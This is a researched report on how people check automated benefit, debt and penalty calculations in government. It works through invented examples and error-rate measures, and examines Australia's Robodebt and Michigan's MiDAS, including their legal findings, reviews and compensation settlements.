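# Human oversight of automated tools that calculate amounts in public administration

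## How an official amount is calculated, and where a person can check it

Governments use software for many calculations, including what a family receives in benefits, what a taxpayer owes, how large a debt to the state has grown and, in some courts and prisons, the date a sentence ends. In this report, a calculation tool is software that turns facts about a person into a legal or financial amount. In Britain a single ministry pays benefits to around 24.3 million people, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), so even a low error rate there affects many households.

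Human oversight is the checking people do around these tools, before or after a figure goes out. How much it achieves depends on the kind of mistake and on what the checker can see.

### One award, worked through

An invented benefit gives a single adult $600 a month and adds $200 for each child. A claimant may earn $300 a month without losing anything. Above that, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Ana has one child and earns $700 a month.

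The inputs are one adult, one child and Ana's earnings of $700. The tool adds $600 for the adult and $200 for the child to get $800. It then subtracts the $300 exemption from Ana's earnings, halves the remaining $400, and deducts the resulting $200 from the $800. The award is $600, and a careful clerk working by hand would get the same amount.

An amount can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, because a fact is wrong or missing. If a caseworker types $900 instead of $700, Ana gets $500, which is $100 too little. If nobody records the child, she gets $400. Ana can also cause an error herself if she gets a raise and forgets to report it. In US food assistance, reviewers traced about 57% of the discrepancies behind payment errors in fiscal year 2023 to the agency and 42% to the household, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program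 (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025). More than half of the discrepancies concerned income.

A rule can also misstate the law. If the legislature raises the exemption from $300 to $400 and nobody updates the software, Ana still gets $600 when she should get $650, and nearly everyone else who earns more than $400 is also short by $50. A similar failure in Australia affected cancellations rather than amounts. A 2022 change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments. Nobody coded that step, so the system kept cancelling payments automatically, and officials did not exercise the discretion either. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes the case, drawing on the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

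Sometimes the rule is correct and the case does not fit it. Ana's employer pays her every four weeks, so once a year two paydays land in the same calendar month. The tool counts $1,400 as that month's earnings and cuts the award to $250, although Ana is no richer than before. Whoever wrote the rule had in mind people with one payday a month. (A court might decide that the law never meant this, in which case the rule misstated it all along. The border is not sharp.)

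The last source of error is faulty code or arithmetic. For example, the tool should subtract $300 from $700 and then halve the result, but a programmer misplaces a bracket, so it halves $700 first and then subtracts $300. The reduction comes to $50 instead of $200, and Ana gets $750. Anyone who compares the code with the written specification can find the misplaced bracket. They would not find the outdated $300 exemption this way, because it appears in both the code and the specification, so someone also has to check the statute.

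In the Australian case, reviewers traced coded rules back to law and policy. But the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) acknowledges that they did not look at decisions made by people, or at systems in partner agencies such as Services Australia. The officials with the new discretion worked at Services Australia.

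### How different tools go wrong

Calculating Ana's benefit requires only a rules-based system, which applies steps that people wrote in advance. It always produces the same award from the same facts, so it also repeats any mistake in those steps. With the misplaced bracket, every entitled claimant who earns over $600 gets $150 too much each month until somebody corrects the line.

Researchers disagree about whether this sameness helps. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that decisions on US disability benefits differ markedly from one human official to the next. They argue that a single algorithm could be more consistent, and may be easier to fix than a large workforce is to retrain. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, look at failed rules-based systems in US benefit programmes and find harm on a larger scale, causes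 that are harder to detect, and repairs that are harder to make, both for the individual and for the system. The two papers seem to be about different kinds of repair. Moving a bracket is quick, but it is a much bigger job to find everyone whom the old version overpaid, work out what each should have received, and decide whether to ask for the money back.

A statistical model works from patterns in past cases and often produces a score instead of an award. Since May 2022 the British ministry has used one to flag possibly fraudulent claims for Universal Credit, the benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes (Civil Service World, *Fraud and error*). In *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the National Audit Office counted one machine learning model in use and four more in development or testing.

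Such a model's errors are probabilistic. Suppose it gives Ana's claim a one in five chance of being wrong. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 claims with that score are in order, but the score doesn't show which ones. People who resemble few of the past cases are likely to fare worst. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of disabled people, whom the data often represent poorly.

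Language models are AI systems that developers train on text, and they can read documents and answer in words or figures. They usually choose each word partly by chance, so they can give different answers to the same case. A model might return $700 from Ana's payslip on Monday and $770 on Tuesday, so one correct test is weak evidence about the next run. Language models can also cause harm indirectly. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe chatbots that answer applicants' questions. An applicant who follows a wrong answer may fill in the form incorrectly, and a rules-based system then applies its rules correctly to a wrong fact. The applicant may even be accused of fraud.

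### Counting the errors

Errors in calculated amounts can be measured in two ways. The case error rate is the share of decisions that contain an error of a stated kind. The payment error rate is the money overpaid plus the money underpaid, as a share of all money paid. Five invented payments show how much the two rates can differ.

| Claimant | Due | Paid | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $600 | $600 | none |
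| Ben | $500 | $510 | $10 over |
| Carla | $700 | $690 | $10 under |
| Dev | $400 | $700 | $300 over |
| Ewa | $800 | $500 | $300 under |

Four of the five payments are wrong, so the case error rate is 80%. The errors total $620 on $3,000 paid, so the payment error rate is 20.7%. If only Ben's and Carla's payments were wrong, the case error rate would be 40% and the payment error rate 0.7%. If only Dev's and Ewa's were wrong, the case error rate would still be 40%, but the payment error rate would be 20%.

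In real programmes, the share of cases with errors also differs from the share of money paid wrongly. In 2025-26 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions paid the wrong amount on 7 in 100 State Pension claims, but overpaid only 0.2% of the money and underpaid 0.3%. It found 24 in 100 Universal Credit claims wrong, with 8.5% of the money overpaid and 0.4% underpaid. US food assistance had errors in 16.07% of cases and 11.68% of dollars in fiscal year 2023. Unusually, Alaska's error rate was higher for dollars (60.37%) than for cases (54.79%), which can happen only when the average error in a wrong case is larger than the average payment.

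The table also shows why overpayments and underpayments must be added together. Each comes to $310, so subtracting one from the other would show no error, because the agency owed $3,000 and paid $3,000. Yet Dev may get a demand for $300 and Ewa may be behind on the rent. The White House Office of Management and Budget accordingly told US agencies in 2003 to estimate the gross total, not the net. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger organisation, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million, pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Adding the three errors gives a rate of 6%, while netting would give 4%.

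The definition says "of a stated kind" because agencies count different things. The US food programme left errors below $54 out of its 2023 payment error rate, so the rate would not include the errors in Ben's and Carla's cases. The British ministry disregards only errors of 10p a week or less when it counts wrong claims. It counts underpayments only when officials caused them, and publishes separately what claimants lose through their own mistakes. It also does a little netting within a single claim, since the Department for Work and Pensions' *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) excludes an error that an opposite error on the same benefit could offset.

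Some errors involve no wrong amount. FRAC reports that under the US food programme's rules, a case can count as an error because a rent form lacks the landlord's telephone number, even if the household received the correct amount. Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, likewise counts payments with insufficient documents as errors, according to MACPAC's *Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM)*. British and American error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

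The largest gap in the payment error rate is that it leaves out people who get nothing. If the agency wrongly refused a sixth claimant, Farid, who was due $600, the rate would stay at 20.7%, because he received no payment to check. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026) lists application denials, lateness and faulty notices among the things the American rate does not measure. The British sample also covers only claims that are being paid.

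### Where people check

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, distinguishes systems that decide a case from those that help a person decide it by recommending a decision, summarising the case or gathering facts. When the whole process is automated, from claim to payment or demand, no person makes a decision and some of the checks described below disappear.

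A person can first catch an error when the facts are entered. A caseworker with Ana's payslip in hand can notice that an entry of $70 should be $700, or ask why the form lists a school but no child. At this stage, the caseworker cannot see anything Ana has not disclosed or what the tool will later do with the figures. If the earnings come straight from another database, they may reach the tool without anyone looking at the payslip.

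An official who approves a result sees the amount before it goes out, and some agencies add a pre-payment review, which is a second check of the case. Either can stop an award that looks absurd, but $750 for a working parent with one child looks plausible. The approver would have to redo the calculation to find the misplaced bracket, and has little reason to do so when the screen shows only the total. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this even less likely.

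Overriding goes further, because the official replaces the tool's result or dismisses its warning. It is the natural remedy for Ana's month with two paydays, provided the official has the legal power and the software allows it. Legislatures often grant that power as discretion, for instance by writing that a decision-maker "may" do something, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman explains. An official can also replace a right figure with a wrong one, so the override may itself need checking. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells Australian officials preparing legislation to consider whether the substituted decision is open to review on its merits. An official who corrects Ana's award sees only her case, so unless someone collects the overrides, many officials can correct the same fault without learning that it is widespread.

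A quality control sample is a random sample of finished cases that staff investigate again to estimate the error rate. The British reviewers compare records from several systems, check the case papers and then interview the claimant, usually by telephone, so they can find the raise that Ana never reported. They reviewed 13,043 claims for the 2025-26 figures, about 0.05% of those in payment. That is enough to show that an error is common, but the awards of nearly everyone affected stay uncorrected. A rare fault that affects one Universal Credit claim in 10,000 would probably not appear among the 3,998 that the Department for Work and Pensions sampled. If the reviewers' instructions repeat a misstated rule, the reviewers will mark every award that follows it as correct.

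Reviewers miss ordinary errors too. In the American system, federal staff re-examine part of each state's sample, and in 2023 this raised the national payment error rate from the 11.02% that states had reported to 11.68%. In Guam, the rate rose from 10.27% to 18.01%. Caseworkers could not always have caught the errors that reviewers do find, since reviewers have far more time per case and often have data that caseworkers lack.

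Britain also checks Universal Credit claims through a programme called Targeted Case Review. The National Audit Office reports that staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, and that 20% of those reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect. The programme corrects many more awards than a small random sample can, but because it targets particular claims, the 20% is not an estimate of the error rate across all claims.

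In principle, the hearing officer in an appeal can check more than anyone else. The officer can take evidence about Ana's wages, ask whether the rule suits someone with two paydays in a month, and read the statute for the correct exemption. But this check depends on who appeals and what evidence and arguments they bring. Dev, whose amount is $300 too high, has little reason to appeal, and Ewa may not know that her figure is wrong, because notices are often too vague to show how the agency reached it. Many people who do appeal have no lawyer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that hearing officers often defer to the system's result, or cannot reach a different one because the system has replaced the other criteria they might have used.

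## Robodebt: Australian welfare debts calculated from averaged income

Between July 2015 and November 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used software to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits and to demand the money back. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, ran the scheme through Centrelink, the office that pays benefits. Its main fault was a rule that spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, regardless of what the person had earned each fortnight. Like the outdated exemption in Ana's case, the rule misstated the law.

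### From a year's earnings to a debt

In Australia, a welfare recipient's earnings in a fortnight affect their benefit for that fortnight, so someone with irregular shifts may be due a different amount each time. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight. The tax office's earnings figures came from employers and covered the whole financial year.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a Federal Court judgment on a class action by people who had received the demands, describes how the system calculated debts. The system divided the tax office's income figure evenly over the fortnights under review and compared each result with what the person had reported. Where the comparison pointed to an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the income by a set date. If the person did not reply, or the evidence was insufficient,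 the system treated the averaged amounts as the person's actual earnings, recalculated the benefit and sent a notice demanding the difference.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the software averaged people's income even when they agreed with the tax office's figure, according to the passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Someone who truthfully confirmed a year's earnings could therefore receive a false debt.

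Mia, an invented worker, earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit and correctly reports zero income for each. As with Ana's benefit, the first $150 she earns each fortnight is exempt, and every dollar above that reduces her payment by 50 cents.

| Mia's 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $500 |
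| Earnings above $150 | $0 | $350 |
| Benefit reduction per fortnight | $0 | $175 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,275 |

The $13,000 and the division by 26 are both correct. The debt exists only because the rule assigned half of Mia's wages to months when she earned nothing. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to $2,502.50.

The software often averaged income over the period of employment the employer had given. If Mia's employer had entered her exact dates, the $13,000 would have been spread over the 13 fortnights she worked, and she would have owed nothing. She would have been billed $2,275 if the employer had entered the full financial year. Even correct dates would not have prevented the bill if she had been employed as a casual all year but had worked all her shifts in the first half.

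### The checks that went

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of figures was only a reason to investigate. A compliance officer contacted the recipient, examined the file and could use legal powers to get information from the employer. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their actual earnings. Officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year in this way, according to the Royal Commission passages that Self Employed Australia reproduces.

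Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old pace, officers would have needed more than 40 years to review them. The government expected a savings package to bring in $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt, and could not reach that amount if officers reviewed every file. The software therefore treated the tax office figure as enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. The plan was to handle most cases entirely online, preferably without agency staff.

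The cases that people no longer checked were probably also the weaker ones. The Royal Commission thought that most of the real overpayments for those years had been found in the files already reviewed. A mismatch in one of the remaining files didn't necessarily mean that anyone had been overpaid.

The work of checking passed to recipients, who had to explain earnings from up to five years earlier, although nobody had given them reason to expect this when they claimed. Murphy records that many struggled to get old payslips, bank statements or letters from former employers. An officer could have required the employer to supply the information, but Mia would have had to ask for it as a favour, and the firm might no longer have existed. If she failed to get it, the averaged figure stood.

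To charge the penalty lawfully, the agency had to show that a person had failed to report a change in income. Internal legal advice seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report something, so the same unproven figure served as evidence of both the debt and the misconduct.

Staff were still involved, but a Centrelink worker told a journalist in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to compare the system's results with evidence that the person or the employer had already supplied. The worker also described faults unrelated to averaging, such as counting the same income twice when the system misidentified an employer. The agency publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, but it had meanwhile recognised that it needed to add a manual check. The Royal Commission took this as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

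Collection was also largely automatic, so a case could be almost fully automated from the first letter to the loss of a tax refund. People still receiving benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the agency began withholding part of their payments. For others, the agency could take tax refunds or money in the bank, and computers generated the vast majority of the notices ordering this.

### How many debts were wrong

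The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to a later judgment in the same class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The average claim was roughly $4,070 a person.

These figures count debts without a proper legal basis. They do not measure how much people were overcharged, because some people had received too much benefit. When officials recalculated certain debts from payslips, the new amount was at least as large as what the government had already collected. Other people never had an averaged debt, because they sent in their records after the first letter and the agency used those instead. A case error rate therefore cannot be calculated from the court's totals. The closest estimate comes from the 2015 pilot, whose results implied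 that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case, *Amato*, that one recipient's averaged debt was invalid. Murphy's declaration of June 2021 applies only to decisions based solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. Averaging was unlikely to produce a wrong debt for someone on a fixed salary all year, but many benefit recipients work casually or for part of the year. The judge thought this should have been obvious to the senior officials and ministers in charge.

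### Warnings from inside and outside

The government had legal advice against the method before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that averaging might not fit a law based on actual fortnightly income. Policy advice added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document noting that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the draft Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

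The Royal Commission, in passages that Beach quotes, found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal objection had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) applied a different test to the conduct of Morrison and five officials. It cleared Morrison and three of the officials of corrupt conduct, but found that a fourth had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared.

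Appeals worked for the people who brought them. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The agency kept averaging everyone else's income and did not appeal, although an appeal would have let a court settle the question for all recipients. Murphy thought the agency could have prevented the later hardship by either heeding the decisions or appealing them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended setting up a system to bring such rulings to senior officials' attention and publishing important first-instance decisions.

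By then the scheme had faced months of public criticism. When the Centrelink worker's account reached Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, in January 2017, he took less than 15 minutes to dictate comments for the journalist, none of which addressed incorrect debts. The agency paused the system that month to fix operational problems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry.

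That inquiry could have ended Robodebt, but the Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating consistently with the law, and it started up again. The Department of Social Services had misrepresented its own 2014 legal advice, claiming among other things that the plan had since been changed to address the concerns raised in the advice. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither official for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

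How much ministers and senior officials knew is still partly in dispute. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a blunder. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. Beach, who had its report, thought the case for deliberate or reckless misuse of power was stronger for the period from 2017. No trial has tested this, since the parties settled.

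The government's own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The scheme stopped two months later.

### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected on averaged debts, and soon afterwards it said it would reduce the unpaid ones to zero. It had returned $707.9 million by the first settlement, under which it paid a further $112 million, including legal costs. Most people who had repaid invalid debts got a share of that payment, calculated like interest on the money the government had held.

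The documents from the Royal Commission led two members of the class action to try to reopen the case. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million. Up to $475 million is for compensation, of which $35 million goes to a company that funded the litigation. Another $60 million may go to administration and $13.5 million to legal costs. Together, the two settlements could cost $660.5 million beyond the refunds.

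Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is $1,750 for people from whom the government took money they did not owe. It is $1,000 for people who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they had paid, if they can show that the demand harmed them. Individual claims may bring more but require evidence. For the first time, the settlement also covers people with a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt demand contributed materially to that death. About 116,000 people had registered. According to projections before the court, the fixed payments will be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

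### Unlawful cancellations after Robodebt

The Royal Commission recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. When the Commission reported in July 2023, another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, had been operating unlawfully for more than a year. The framework penalises job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Its fault, which did not involve calculation, was that it kept cancelling payments after the law had given officials discretion over cancellations.

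In April 2022 the law changed so that officials "may", rather than "must", cancel a payment after repeated failures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman puts the number of job seekers affected up to July 2024 at 964, with another 45 cancelled automatically under a related provision after the department had decided to stop. This was far fewer people than Robodebt affected, but each lost a whole payment. They normally had to wait four weeks and apply again, which at the ordinary 2025 rates meant going without at least $1,430.

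In these cases, an official decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded the failure. The computer then cancelled the payment at once, before anyone had considered whether cancellation was the right response. The person might, for instance, have missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

The agencies could have caught this while the law was still a draft. In April 2021 Services Australia asked the employment department what the removal of "must" would mean and called a meeting on it "critically important". The department replied that it did not intend any process to change, and Services Australia seems not to have pursued the matter. The department's policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment.

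Quality assurance missed the fault for similar reasons. Services Australia's checking system was meant to find decisions that the law did not support, but both agencies believed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so a checker would have had no reason to mark one as wrong. The department tested its software against its business rules, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the legislation.

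Outside lawyers advising on another matter raised the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations, including four months after it received draft legal advice that made the risk fairly clear. During that time it left job seekers to bear the consequences of its uncertainty. The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations not resume until the department had corrected its systems and policies. DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) confirms that the department accepted this recommendation.

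## MiDAS: unemployment fraud findings in Michigan, with and without staff involvement

Nearly two years before Robodebt began, Michigan was billing people on the basis of averaged earnings, with much larger penalties than Robodebt's. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud and to recover the money. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and published separate results for those the computer had made alone and those the computer had passed to an investigator. No such comparison is available for Robodebt.

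### From a mismatch to a bill

MiDAS was a rules-based system. The agency wrote the rules, known as logic trees, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded them. The fullest account of how the rules worked is in a December 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit brought by five people accused of fraud.

The software checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Some of these differences had innocent causes. Northern Express describes a part-time worker whose employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had earned in each week. The figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified her case as fraud.

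After finding a difference, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used the post. According to the plaintiffs in *Zynda v. Arwood*, an earlier case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the form asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. It did not tell them what they were supposed to have misreported.

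MiDAS could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. It recorded intentional fraud if a person did not answer in time, and certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even when the person denied any intent.

The bill consisted of the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount, depending on whether the overpayment had reached $500. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first of the five plaintiffs, was charged $7,095 for benefits and a $28,380 penalty. A claimant who did not appeal within 30 days got a demand that also included interest. If the claimant still did not pay, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

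### Quarterly wages spread over weeks

Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged earnings. It spread an employer's quarterly total over the weeks of the quarter. The agency had adopted a recommendation from a consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, to prorate earnings when the employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible figures. In a 2021 ruling in the Cahoo case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the results "falsified evidence".

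Suppose Leo, an invented claimant, earns $3,900 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and correctly reports no earnings for the other nine. Averaging gives him $300 in each of those weeks. If that would have reduced his weekly benefit by $150, he has a false overpayment of $1,350. A fourfold penalty adds $5,400, which brings the bill to $6,750. (With Robodebt's 10% penalty it would have been $1,485.)

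MiDAS calculated the amount and made the fraud finding in the same step. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the system automatically found fraud if someone reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned something. Leo's truthful reports of zero income would have been enough to trigger a fraud finding.

The court record appears to contain a real example. MiDAS attributed exactly $733.45 in wages to Khadija Cole, another of the plaintiffs, in every week from early April to late June 2014. It calculated that she had been overpaid $362 in each of the 13 weeks, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824. The uniform wages suggest that the software had divided a quarterly total of about $9,535 evenly across the weeks. Cole's actual weekly earnings are unclear. During her bankruptcy, she later admitted fraud in a settlement with the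 agency that reduced the amount she had to pay to $7,523.83.

### Notices that people did not see

Many people lost by default because they did not know the agency had sent them a questionnaire. It posted questionnaires to online accounts that people had little reason to open once their benefits had ended, or mailed them to old addresses. Some claims dated back to 2007, according to Government Technology. The email alerts were generic, and the new questionnaire, unlike the old one, did not warn that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud.

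In the notices that followed, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought the person had acted intentionally. It gave the 30-day limit for appeals but did not mention that people could appeal late for good cause. A state audit in April 2016 also found that the agency needed to do more to tell people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

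Some people were aware of the findings. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails from time to time, and the court threw out the claim of another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, partly because someone had opened his online account on the day the findings arrived.

A prompt appeal did not necessarily stop collection. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recounts the case of Grant Bauserman, who protested a $19,910 bill on time. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later, the agency decided that he had been entitled to his benefits all along, and it later returned the money.

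### Which error rate is which

The error rates in circulation describe different groups of cases.

| Share of findings reversed | Findings reviewed | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 22,427 | Computer alone, first review |
| 47.5% | 14,454 | Some staff involvement, interim result |
| 85% | 40,195 | Computer alone, final result |
| 44% | 22,589 | Referred to an investigator, final result |
| 70% | 62,784 | Both groups together, final result |

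The 93% comes from the agency's first review, which reversed 20,965 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The last three rows are from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Their figures are consistent, since 85% of the larger group and 44% of the smaller one add up to about 44,100 reversals, or 70% of the two groups combined. The final review excluded 4,955 cases already settled on appeal.

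The reversal rate fell from 93% to 85%, probably because the agency reversed fewer of the cases added later. If the final group of fully automated findings includes the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,768. The 85% figure is therefore the better one for all fully automated findings.

The 93% figure has nevertheless spread much further. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it to all of the more than 60,000 findings. The Sixth Circuit attributed it to the state's Auditor General, but the plaintiffs' lawyers later conceded that the state had never produced a report with that figure and that they had taken it from news articles. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure, 92%, which it derives from an audit that found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding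 affirmed. That figure covers only people who appealed, who are not a random sample of the accused.

### A wrong finding and a wrong sum

All these percentages count reversed findings of fraud, so they are case error rates. They do not measure how often MiDAS got the overpayment wrong. According to the agency, most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. If Leo had been overpaid $1,350 through an honest mistake, the $1,350 would have been correct and the $5,400 penalty wrong. If the overpayment had been calculated from averaged wages, both amounts could be wrong.

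Reviewers reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers were often hard to persuade to provide one. Some people whose findings were reversed for lack of a breakdown may still have been overpaid.

Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a later state audit found the agency had also set penalties too low in 49.4% of cases, because it had programmed MiDAS incorrectly. The auditors estimated that the agency might have missed $840 million in penalties. This error concerns the amount charged for fraud, not the accuracy of the fraud findings.

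### What staff involvement changed

The rate of wrong findings was 44% among cases sent to an investigator and 85% among those that were not, but this gap may overstate or understate the investigators' effect. Cases were not assigned to the two groups at random, and the agency's announcement does not explain how the system chose which ones to refer. If investigators tended to get cases with more evidence, such as a written reply or an employer's documents, those findings would have held up better whoever made them. If they got the doubtful ones, they reduced errors by more than the gap suggests.

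The agency also applied the label of staff involvement loosely. In May 2017 it counted about 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement". By August the group referred to an investigator had fallen to 22,589, although the total under review had grown. Court records show that staff involvement could be slight. Employees opened both of Cole's cases, and MiDAS then moved each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but the log shows automatic changes seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

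Even when employees made the decision, they used the same logic trees as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire still led to a finding of fraud. Michelle Davison's file has employees' names beside every step but one in the relevant period. A notice sent to her old address came back undelivered, and she later gave the agency her new address by phone. The agency did not resend the questionnaire and issued another fraud finding a few weeks later. She won a late appeal in 2017.

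In the interim results for the staff group, 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). These reversals made up about 34% of all the cases reviewed, while reversals for all other reasons made up about 13%. An investigator who followed the agency's policy would have repeated the averaging error however carefully they read the file. To avoid it, they would have had to reject the policy or insist that the employer provide the missing weekly figures.

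Some of the other errors were easier to catch. In 15% of the reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator might have done the first time. The agency also had plans that could have made staff less likely to disagree with the computer. CSG had suggested that MiDAS recommend decisions for examiners to review, but that examiners need a manager's approval to disagree. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. The tender that CSG helped write went further and required software that could decide cases without staff.

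Pak's case came closest to a proper human review. One employee entered his handwritten answers, and another swore that she had decided the case on the information available, including an earlier fraud finding against him. The court was satisfied that people had been involved and had evidence to consider. The agency still reversed the findings when it eventually let him appeal again.

The 44% is good evidence that this kind of staff involvement left many wrong findings in place, but how many it prevented is unknown. To find out, the agency would have had to send a random share of the flagged cases to investigators, then review those cases and the rest by the same standard.

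### The return to human decisions

Staff helped stop the automatic fraud findings by noticing a pattern across cases. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, testified that she turned the findings off in August 2015 after employees reported fraud findings over matters such as late filing. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, said he had repeatedly advised against the logic trees for fraud, without success. The US Department of Labor told the agency in September 2015 that an automated system may not make such decisions. The agency disputed this reading of the rules but did not turn the automatic findings back on.

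In early 2017 the agency settled the Zynda case. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) sets out the terms. Trained staff would review all potential fraud cases, and the agency would send notices by post as well as email and suspend collection while an appeal was pending. Employers would have to report wages in a way that let the agency assign them to particular weeks, which addressed the averaging error. The legislature later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment.

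By then the bills had done lasting damage. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and people who still fail credit checks. Bridge Michigan reports that Jason Doss learned from a reduced pay cheque in March 2015 that he supposedly owed $84,000. The debt appeared to concern benefits he had already successfully defended before a judge.

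The 2017 review led to refunds of $20.8 million, an average of about $470 per reversed finding. The average is low partly because the agency had often collected nothing. In the interim review of staff-involved cases, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversals.

Compensation took longer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Bauserman and others could seek damages from the state for depriving them of their property without due process. The class action settled for $20 million, separate from the refunds. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023) announced the deadlines for responding.

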